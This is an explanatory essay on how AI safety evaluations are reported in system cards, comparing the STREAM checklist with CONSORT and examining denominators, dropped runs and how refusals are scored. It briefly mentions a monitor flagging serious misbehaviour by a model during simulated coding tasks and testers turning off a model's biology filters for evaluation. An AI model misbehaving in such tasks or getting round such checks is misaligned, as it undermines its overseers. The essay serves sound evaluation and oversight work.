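# Reporting standards and internal consistency checks for published AI safety evaluations

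## What a safety evaluation report contains and what can go wrong in it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, or would do harm itself. Large developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run many of these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, also called a model card or model report. Governments, journalists and customers use these documents to judge whether a release was reasonable. No settled rules govern what goes into the cards, although they look like scientific papers, with tables and error bars. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that ran until March 2026.

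Medicine and psychology faced a similar problem earlier. Clinical researchers wrote checklists for reporting trials, and researchers in metascience, the study of how research is done, built tools that find errors in published numbers. It is still unclear how well those checklists and tools suit system cards, since chatbot tests, unlike drug trials, can be rerun overnight.

### How a test produces a score

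The basic unit of an evaluation is the item, which is one question, request or task with a rule for what counts as success. A run is one attempt by the model at an item. Engineers often use other words. Anthropic's practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, uses "task" for an item and "trial" for a run. A language model picks its words partly at random, and two runs of the same item can end differently, so careful testers run each item several times.

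A grader then marks the output. The grader may be a few lines of code that check whether a program works, a human expert, or a second language model with a marking scheme. Code is cheap and repeatable, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the answer comes in an unexpected form. A model can mark free text, but its marks vary from one occasion to the next, and someone has to check them against human judgement. Experts are slow and expensive. The score is usually the number of items or runs marked as a success divided by the total number of items or runs, which is called the denominator.

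Many current tests give the model a job that takes many steps, using a browser or a command line. For this the model needs a scaffold, which is software that sends it prompts, passes on its tool calls and runs it in a loop. Anthropic points out that such a test measures the scaffold and the model working together. Changing the scaffold may therefore change the score, even with the same model.

A reported success rate depends on how testers combine repeated runs. Suppose a model succeeds at an item in 75% of runs and gets three tries. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Both figures accurately summarise the same behaviour, and which one fits depends on the question. For misuse, a single success by the attacker is often what matters. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker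 gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time.

### Capabilities, behaviour and people

A dangerous-capability benchmark measures whether a model can do things like design a virus or break into a server. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards around Fable. It includes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions with images, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. A low score on this kind of benchmark is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They write better prompts, supply tools, and sometimes test a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse.

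Tests of harmful compliance or misbehaviour measure what a model does when it has the choice. Some present the model with harmful requests and measure how often it complies. Others give the model tasks and check for unauthorised actions. For example, OpenAI reran more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in simulation and counted how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes between attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses and measuring its propensity, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way.

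Trials with human participants, often called uplift studies, measure how much better people perform a task with the model than with what they already had, such as an internet search. OpenAI ran an early one on GPT-4. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) recounts that the company recruited both experts and students and split the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent. Uplift studies are the safety evaluations most like clinical trials. They are also slow, so they can have few participants. For Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic compared two teams that included specialists in plant disease with three that did not.

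### From a score to a claim about risk

A score can't show how dangerous a model is until someone defines what the score means. Anthropic does this through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments that defines levels of capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few specialists whom a project to make and use a novel weapon would otherwise need.

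For CB-1, Anthropic set thresholds before reaching its verdict. On two long virology tasks, a score above 0.80 would be notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the threshold was the experts' average, and the model scored more than twice that. On another test, which requires DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, the model met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well short of even the "low concern" threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities and kept the corresponding safeguards. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2, relying heavily on weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas. People reached both verdicts by weighing the evidence, not by applying a formula to the scores.

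The best-known criticism of these documents concerns that last step. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the companies published results without explaining why the results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four reported biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Yet OpenAI said the model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without explaining how it had reached that view or what result would change it. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro based on six multiple-choice tests, without comparing its scores to those of humans. Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were, and that outsiders could not tell by how much.

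The main complaint concerns the step from result to conclusion. A company could report every number correctly, with enough detail for a journal, and still not explain how the numbers support its conclusion. Anthropic's later treatment of CB-1 is better because it presents the cutoff, score and verdict together, and they are consistent. The verdict is also cautious, which is easier to justify than a claim of safety alongside a high score.

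### Four faults

Short of that final inference, a published result can fail in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

The test may be badly designed and measure something other than what its name suggests. Anthropic writes that the automatic marking in the DNA test above may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not yield a working virus, and it plans to drop the test. Smaller flaws also distort results. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found items that told the model to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looked in one particular place. Readers can learn of such faults only if the developer describes the test in enough detail or admits them.

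A sound test can be badly reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, gives the example of ProtocolQA, a published set of laboratory questions. OpenAI turned its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for the o3 report. That may well have improved the test, but readers who know the original cannot interpret the new score unless the company documents what it changed. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy all 28 of its criteria with poor tests, as long as a reader could see that they were poor. Omissions are the easiest fault to find from the report alone, because the reader needs only a list of what should be there. They are also common. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which brings together 101,843 results on 5,816 models, found systematic gaps in what developers and others disclose.

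A report contradicts itself when two of its numbers cannot both be true, or when one is impossible given another. For example, a table might list 3 failures in 200 while the summary gives a failure rate of 2.5%. A patient reader can find a contradiction using only the report, provided the developer published enough figures to compare. When Anthropic described an outside firm's attempts to get hacking help from Fable 5.1, it reported 11 candidate breaks: one that its policy allowed, six that produced no working exploit, and four that produced one with a second model's help. Readers can check that these add up to 11, which they could not have done if the company had written "a few candidate breaks, mostly harmless". A report with fewer figures has fewer chances to contradict itself, which perversely rewards developers for leaving figures out.

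Not every mismatch is an error. The same card gives two sets of scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. In one, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55. In the other, Opus 5 leads by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic notes that it had updated the test's software, and without that note the figures would look like a mistake.

Last, the result may not be reproducible, because someone else who repeats the test gets a different answer or cannot repeat it at all. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 review by a Norwegian research centre, concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. The review found similar practices across the industry. A reader can sometimes tell from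 the document that such an obstacle exists, but not whether a second attempt would give the same result. Full disclosure does not always remove the obstacle, since, as McCaslin and colleagues note, the model version or the test items may be private.

### Two traditions

Reporting guidelines in medicine arose because methodologists who read published trials closely in the 1990s kept finding that the reports omitted how patients were assigned to treatments or how many had dropped out. Without such details, readers could not tell a good trial from a bad one. The guidelines are checklists of what every report must contain, and the best known is CONSORT, for randomised trials. A checklist makes a trial's weaknesses visible but does not directly improve the trial. It also does little to stop someone determined to conceal problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker Merck,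 by their account, purposely obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market.

Error-detection tools check a finished report using only its printed numbers, so they work even when outsiders cannot see the underlying data. Psychologists developed several of them in the 2010s, when doubts about famous findings were spreading and many authors would not share their data. One of them, the GRIM test, checks whether a reported average or percentage is arithmetically possible given the number of observations. A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what caused it, which could be, for example, a typing error, a miscounted denominator or fraud. Passing the test is very weak evidence that the numbers are correct. The approach should suit safety evaluations, because many of their scores are simple counts of items passed and failed.

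### Model X

Imagine a system card for a fictional Model X with this sentence in it: "Model X complied with 1.5% of 200 harmful requests; its predecessor complied with 4.0%." Behind it are 3 requests for the new model and 8 for the old one, out of the same 200. The arithmetic is right, and a company could print the sentence in perfectly good faith. Most readers would take from it that the new model is safer. They would still not know:

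- Whether both models faced the same requests. As written, the 200 belongs to Model X alone, and 4.0% could just as well be 2 out of 50. If the older figure came from an earlier card, the comparison may be worthless: OpenAI warns that graders, datasets and policies change, and that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable.
- Where the requests came from. OpenAI deliberately built one of its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. On a set like that the predecessor starts at a disadvantage.
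- Whether 200 is all of them, or what remained after the testers set aside items that crashed or that the grader could not mark.
- How many runs each request got. If a model complies with some request 5% of the time, one run will probably miss it, while ten runs have a 40% chance of catching it at least once.
- What counted as complying, and who decided. Is a refusal followed by half the recipe a refusal? With only three cases, a single marking error moves the result to 1.0% or 2.0%.
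- Which version of the model this was, and what surrounded it. Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful prompts when Anthropic tested it with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), and to 0.47% with the instructions used on the company's own website. That is a factor of eleven for one model.
- How easily chance could produce a gap of five requests.
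- How many other comparisons the company made, and whether it picked this one before or after seeing the results.
- How bad the three cases were, and what rate would have led the company to hold the model back.

Most of these gaps would not take long to fill. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their standard, many criteria needed only a few sentences.

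## Reporting checklists, from clinical trials to system cards

A reporting guideline is a fixed list of questions, like those about Model X, that every author has to answer. Medical journals have used such lists long enough for researchers to measure how much they help, while STREAM dates only from 2025.

### Writing and enforcing CONSORT

CONSORT first appeared in 1996, and its fourth version came out in April 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest revision. The team collected published comments on the previous version and evidence on what biases trials, then drew up a list of possible changes. They put the list to a Delphi survey, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants and the third had 290. Most were statisticians or other methodologists, and 17 were patient representatives. Thirty experts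 then discussed the results online for two days, with anonymous polls where they disagreed. The polls were advisory, and a smaller executive group settled the wording.

The result is a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram showing how many participants entered the trial, dropped out and were analysed. Seven items are new. Among other things, authors now have to report how they looked for harms, how they handled missing data and how staff delivered the treatment in practice. A new section on open science brings together the trial's registration, protocol, analysis plan, data, code, funding and conflicts of interest. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality, since it covers only what authors report.

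Journals can compel authors to follow CONSORT because they can reject papers, a power the CONSORT group lacks. By 2012, more than 600 journals endorsed CONSORT, according to *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012). Endorsement may mean only a recommendation in the instructions to authors, but stricter journals, such as *BMJ Open*, *Trials* and *PLOS ONE*, require a completed checklist showing where each item appears in the manuscript. Editors seem to vary a good deal in how they use the checklist, and Turner and colleagues found too little public information to study this.

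### How much checklists help

Turner and colleagues pooled 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In comparisons between journals, reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, though only five differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. One of the five concerned allocation concealment, which means keeping the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). Endorsing and non-endorsing journals did not differ in how completely their reports described the treatments themselves.

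None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors anyway, and reporting may have improved over time for other reasons. Three of the five reviewers also lead the CONSORT group. Hopewell and colleagues concede that this evidence cannot prove cause and effect. They also slightly misstate the result as 25 of 27 "checklist items", when the 27 measures were 22 items, four sub-items on blinding and a total score. They leave out that only five differences were significant.

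Experiments on the review process provide better evidence. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials with medical journals. For half the manuscripts, the journal emailed the peer reviewers a list of ten important and often neglected items and asked them to check for these. In the trial on finished studies, the published papers reported 69.3% of the items adequately with the reminder and 66.6% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible. In the trial on study protocols, the figures were 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it.

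*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a more laborious method that did work. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked eight core items in 12 manuscripts and sent the authors specific requests, while another 12 manuscripts went through ordinary review. After revision, the checked manuscripts reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items adequately, against 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the gain was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Each check took about 87 minutes. The trial was small and limited to one journal, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected.

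Compliance is still patchy after three decades. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 open-access reports. The share of checklist items reported rose from 27% in papers from before 1990 to 57% in papers from 2010 onwards. Only 2.2% of all the papers gave the location of the protocol. These figures are approximate because human reviewers judged 81% of a sample of the model's decisions fully correct. The paper's counts for the four periods also add up to 18,952, leaving 2,089 reports unaccounted for.

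A checklist probably helps somewhat, and helps more if someone competent compares it with the document. That comparison is harder to arrange for system cards, because developers publish them without going through an editor.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The process was much smaller than the CONSORT revision and had no survey rounds. The team started from an earlier checklist by one of its members and, before finishing STREAM, had five people score two real system cards to see whether their scores agreed.

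The criteria fall into six categories:

- Threat relevance has three criteria. The developer explains which danger a test bears on and which scores would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and gives an example item with an answer.
- Test construction, grading and scoring has nine. Three cover the number of items, their format and scoring, and the origin and quality control of the marking scheme. If people do the grading, three more cover who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model does it, three others cover which model, how it graded and whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other models.
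- Model elicitation has three: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques themselves.
- Model performance also has three: summary figures such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline performance has five. Three apply if the developer compares the model with people, and cover who the people were, how they scored and how testers got good performance out of them. The remaining two apply if there is no human comparison, and cover the reason and what the developer used instead.
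- Results interpretation has five. The developer links its overall conclusion to the evidence and states what results would have overturned that conclusion. It also predicts how models will perform in the near future, gives the time that staff had to interpret the results before release, and describes notable disagreements among them.

The last category has the least in common with CONSORT. It addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies did not explain how their results implied safety. It includes the criterion on time because developers often test under commercial pressure, and a team with two days to read its results will probably miss things a team with three weeks would catch.

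Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one. On the thresholds criterion, a developer earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence either way. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them and state whether it set them before the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, a score below 60%, the level of undergraduate novices, would rule out expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would call for further testing. The system card gets credit only for information it contains, so human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper don't count.

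### What carries over from trials

The table below pairs CONSORT's items with their closest equivalents in a benchmark test without human participants. The numbers in brackets are the item numbers in the two checklists.

| Transfer | CONSORT 2025 item | Counterpart in a safety evaluation | Nearest STREAM criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Access to protocol and analysis plan (3) | Access to the test plan, marking scheme and planned analysis | Whether the developer preregistered what would overturn its conclusion (6.ii) |
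| Direct | Changes after the start (10) | Changes to items, grader, scaffold or cutoffs after the first runs, with reasons | Departures from a published benchmark only (2.ii) |
| Direct | Losses and exclusions (22b) | Items and runs that testers dropped, with reasons | Number of items used, out of the full test (2.i) |
| Direct | Harms (15, 27) | Unintended effects of the testing, such as an agent acting on a real website | None |
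| Direct | Funding and conflicts of interest (5a, 5b) | Who paid the testers, and what say the developer had in their report | None |
| Adapted | Eligibility (12a) | Rules for choosing items and model versions | How testers chose a subset of items (2.i) |
| Adapted | Intervention, as planned and as delivered (13, 24a) | Model version, safeguards, prompts and scaffold, and anything that failed during the runs | Model elicitation (3.i to 3.iii) |
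| Adapted | Outcomes (14) | What counts as success, and how repeated runs combine into a score | Scoring method and summary figures (2.ii, 4.i) |
| Adapted | Blinding (20a) | Whether graders knew which model wrote an answer | Grading process (2.iv-b, 2.v-b) |
| None | Randomisation and concealment (17a to 19) | None | None |
| None | Other care during the trial (24b) | None | None |
| None | Participants' characteristics (25) | None, unless people supply a comparison score | Description of the human sample (5.i-a) |

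Trialists randomise patients to make the groups alike, because each patient can usually take only one of the two treatments. Model evaluations don't need this step because two models can attempt exactly the same test items, which gives a cleaner comparison than any random split. Nearly all of CONSORT applies again once a study includes human participants, as uplift studies do.

The items that transfer most easily from clinical trial checklists are the ones STREAM covers worst. It has no criterion on who paid for a test, which matters when a developer hires an outside firm and may want a say in what the firm publishes. It also has no criterion on discarded runs, so a developer could earn the full point for correctly reporting the number of test items without mentioning that a tenth of the runs had crashed. Reporting both would take developers little effort, because they already have the information.

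### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. The Gemini card had only one initial scorer. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might reasonably score some criteria differently.

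Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three cards, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any card. Individual tests did much worse than these combined results suggest. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

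Of the three companies' cards, only Google DeepMind's gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it was also the only one to leave out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the Gemini results, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The original card showed only that the new model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

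No card gave an example item, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. These were three of the seven criteria that no card met. Anthropic, for instance, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. A high score on such a test would be hard to interpret, since the questions might ask for simple facts or for a workable plan. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say what combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

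Reed and colleagues do not explain why they count 23 criteria when STREAM has 28. It is probably because some criteria are alternatives. A test with human graders and a human baseline does not need the three criteria for model graders or the two for tests without a human baseline, which leaves 23. The same reasoning explains the 19 for Gemini's multiple-choice tests, which needed neither kind of grader and had no human baseline. It fits less well with the 20 for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, whose open-ended answers presumably needed a person or a model to mark them. Reed and colleagues cannot have reached 23 by leaving out the five criteria on interpretation, because one of those five is among the seven that no card met.

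The paper also numbers the criterion on example items inconsistently, as 1.i, 1.ii and 1.iii in different places. In the paper's own copy of the checklist, the number is 1.iii. This doesn't affect the main findings, but a reader looking up the criterion by number could find the wrong one.

All three cards came out before STREAM, so the scores describe what companies did without the checklist. They cannot show how system cards look in late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and Anthropic's handling of CB-1 in its 2026 card is consistent with that.

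### Other reporting schemes

*Evaluation Cards*, a wider survey from 2026, is less encouraging. It combines results from leaderboards, papers and developers' own reports in one database and flags missing information. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's output. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries contained none of these basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some gaps may exist because a leaderboard dropped a setting that the original source gave. Most of the results also concern general ability rather than danger.

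Its main advantage over STREAM is that software collects information that is already public, so nobody has to fill in a new form. It can therefore cover thousands of models, but it can't judge whether an explanation makes sense. The paper's abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, but the main text gives 12 and 101,955.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a template for reporting the circumstances of a test, including the questions about money that STREAM leaves out. It covers who the testers are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each point, from 0 for no information to 2 for thorough information. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment.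 Readers could therefore rarely tell from these reports whether the testers had reason to please the developer.

Uplift studies need separate rules, since STREAM covers only benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for them, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Several deal with problems that drug trials rarely have, such as the company updating the model halfway through the study or people in the control group using a chatbot at home. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would be hard to meet with the handful of teams in Anthropic's study of plant disease. Unlike CONSORT, the guidelines cover study design as well as reporting. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them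 improves studies.

### What the law requires

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation. Two later sets of rules are more specific about what developers must disclose.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must justify releasing the model, describe the evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This goes beyond STREAM's single example, and random samples are harder to cherry-pick. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get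 only a summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must cover the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they generally have to describe and justify what they removed. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require developers to report a denominator, the number of runs or a confidence interval, so a sentence like the one about Model X could probably appear in a summary unchanged.

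### Details that could help an attacker

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how testers got a model to explain a dangerous procedure would show others how to do it again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorts information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public tier includes the general method, the analysis, the main findings, the study's limitations and an example question with hazardous parts removed. Detailed threat models and methods go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets and training data are shared only with the few parties who need them.

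Under these tiers, the need for secrecy justifies little of what the three cards left out in spring 2025. The industry's own group puts a redacted example question in the public tier, but none of the cards included one. Publishing the number of runs or the reason for excluding an item would rarely help anyone make a weapon.

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum disagree most about elicitation. STREAM requires a detailed description, while the Forum reserves the details for trusted networks. The Forum acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that many experts want the details made public. Without them, readers can't tell how far to trust a low score. The Forum suggests publishing at least the amount of effort spent on elicitation, such as the number of hours.

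To get around this problem, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the card. STREAM then gives the card credit as if the details were public. This seems a sensible compromise, provided that the statement is specific. Readers would learn much more from "We spent two weeks trying to beat the reported score and could not" than from "We reviewed the elicitation methods." They would also need to know what access the reviewers had and who paid them. The reports that Staufer and colleagues scored did worst on these two points.

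### Box-ticking

The other common objection is that people will fill in a checklist without improving the report. This sometimes happens in medicine. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, randomly selected 12 published trials from three journals that require the checklist. Six trial teams had used the wrong version for their type of study. Of the other six, only one had submitted a checklist that fully matched the paper. Others claimed, for example, to have explained how they concealed the allocation when they had written only that someone picked a card blindly. Twelve papers are too few for a reliable rate, but all 12 had passed peer review. The researchers suspect that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors.

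McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM harder to satisfy with empty phrases. They ask specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than vague ones, such as whether a card describes how the test was developed. Answering a specific question falsely means making a false statement of fact, which is riskier for a company than writing a vague paragraph.

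Someone still has to check the answers, even when the questions are specific. The expert at *BMJ Open* needed about an hour and a half to check eight items in one manuscript. At that rate, a system card with a dozen tests and up to 23 applicable criteria for each might take a specialist a week or so. That is little work compared with running the tests, and an outsider could do most of it from the published card.

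## Counting what was tested, dropped and scored

STREAM has no criterion for discarded runs, but under CONSORT (2025), authors list the losses and exclusions in each group, with reasons. The flow diagram shows these in boxes beside a main column, which has one box for each stage of the trial.

Evaluations also lose cases, for example when a simulated website fails to load, the model runs out of time, or the grader crashes. Somebody then has to decide whether each case still counts, and the decision can change the score.

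### From 260 requests to 200

Suppose the developer of Model X had published where its 200 harmful requests came from. The model complied with 3 of the 200, or 1.5%. The last column shows what that rate would be if the testers put back only the requests lost at that stage and counted them either all as safe or all as compliance.

| Stage | Requests left | What dropped out | Rate with these put back |
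|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 260 | | |
| Eligible | 240 | 20 duplicates or requests that reviewers thought harmless | |
| Drawn | 212 | 28 that a random draw left out | |
| Attempted | 210 | 2 that needed a simulated website, which failed to load | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| Completed | 206 | 4 on which the model ran out of time | 1.5% to 3.4% |
| Gradable | 202 | 4 answers that the marking software could not read | 1.5% to 3.4% |
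| Scored | 200 | 2 answers that the grading model refused to mark | 1.5% to 2.5% |

Dropping the 48 requests before the draw was fairly harmless. Nobody had run Model X on them, so its behaviour can't have influenced which ones were dropped. Their removal only changes which kinds of request the rate describes.

The 12 dropped later are more worrying because the model's own responses may have caused some of the losses. A refusal is usually short, so it rarely runs out of time or causes an error in the marking software. A long set of instructions for something dangerous could do either, and a grading model might refuse to read it. In that case, the missing 12 would have a far higher compliance rate than the 200 that remain.

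Testers often discover that an item was ineligible only after models have failed it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people had reviewed the tasks before release. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems in that coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Dropping such items is reasonable, but auditing only failures tends to raise scores, because it misses items that models passed when they shouldn't have.

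### Intention to treat

In clinical trials, intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group they were first assigned to, including those who drop out or never take the drug. Suppose 100 patients get a drug, 100 get a placebo, and 60 in each group recover. Twenty of the drug patients stopped early because of side effects, and none of those 20 recovered. A researcher who leaves them out can report a 75% recovery rate on the drug (60 of 80 patients) against 60% on the placebo, which makes the drug look effective even though it worked no better than the placebo.

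For an evaluation, the counterpart is to keep every drawn item in the denominator, whatever happens to it afterwards. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of how well agents analyse biological data, follows this rule by counting crashed evaluations as failures. *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents find stored instructions, excludes runs that failed for technical reasons, but reports the number of runs attempted alongside the number that gave a valid result, so readers can at least see how many were excluded.

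An item kept in the denominator still needs a result. *SpatialBench* describes its choice as conservative, which is true if the concern is that a developer will exaggerate its model's capabilities. In a safety evaluation, the concern is usually that the developer will understate the model's risks. Counting a crash as a failure to design a virus makes the model look less dangerous, and counting a crash as a harmful request not fulfilled makes it look better behaved. The cautious choice in both cases is to assume the worse outcome or run the item again.

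### Crashes, timeouts and bad marking

AI researchers can rerun a faulty test, which is rarely possible in drug trials. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), researchers repeated any run whose outcome the test setup had decided, using the same task and a clean account. But testers may look harder for technical faults in results they dislike. To guard against this, the protocol in *ETA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for embodied tasks, requires researchers to set the exclusion rules and the main denominator before anyone sees results. If a fault may have affected one side of a paired comparison, they discard the pair.

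Timeouts are harder to classify. *ETA* and *Group of Skills* count an agent that runs out of time in a working environment as a failure, which is fair if the test partly measures speed. The labelling rules in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) sensibly distinguish this from a grader that times out. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the grader scores whatever the agent has produced by the five-hour limit. Only 3.8% of runs reached that limit. They averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest, so leaving them out would raise the overall average by about half a point.

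The choice matters much more on Terminal-Bench, where Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts were timeouts. If an agent passes 60% of its runs and half of its failures are timeouts, dropping the timeouts raises its score to 75%. Extra time also closed a gap of 20 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, GPT 5.4. A low score under a tight time limit is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, since a real attacker can usually wait. An easy precaution is to calculate the result with and without timeouts, as *AM-Bench* (2026) did. Its main comparisons held either way.

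An unreadable answer may be the model's fault if the instructions clearly specified a format. But a recipe can be correct even in the wrong format, so a test of dangerous knowledge should send unreadable answers to a person. It should do the same with answers that the grader failed to mark, since a person can mark them without rerunning the model.

In some evaluations, a language model also plays the user, and its mistakes are easy to overlook. In the study of consumer agents, an audit of all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. The researchers excluded the affected results and counted the exclusions for each model.

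### When a refusal is a success

A refusal is a completed run with a readable answer, but how to score it depends on the question. Refusing is a success if the request is harmful and a failure if it is harmless, and developers test for both. In a capability test, a refusal may hide what the model could have done.

On a capability test of 100 questions, a model might get 50 right, get 30 wrong and refuse 20. It would score 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if the testers leave them out, and 70% if refusals count as successes. For a safety claim, 50% is the least cautious figure. In GPT-6 Astra's capability tests, OpenAI detected refusals and counted them as successes to get a conservative upper limit on performance, according to a passage quoted in the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

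This rule is good for deciding whether a model might be dangerous but bad for comparing models, because a new model that knows no more than its predecessor will score higher if it refuses more often. The commentary suggests that the few large improvements in GPT-6 Astra's biology results are probably artefacts of more frequent refusals. Publishing the three counts separately would show whether they are.

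Testers can also try to prevent refusals. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the testers also tested a variant called "railfree".

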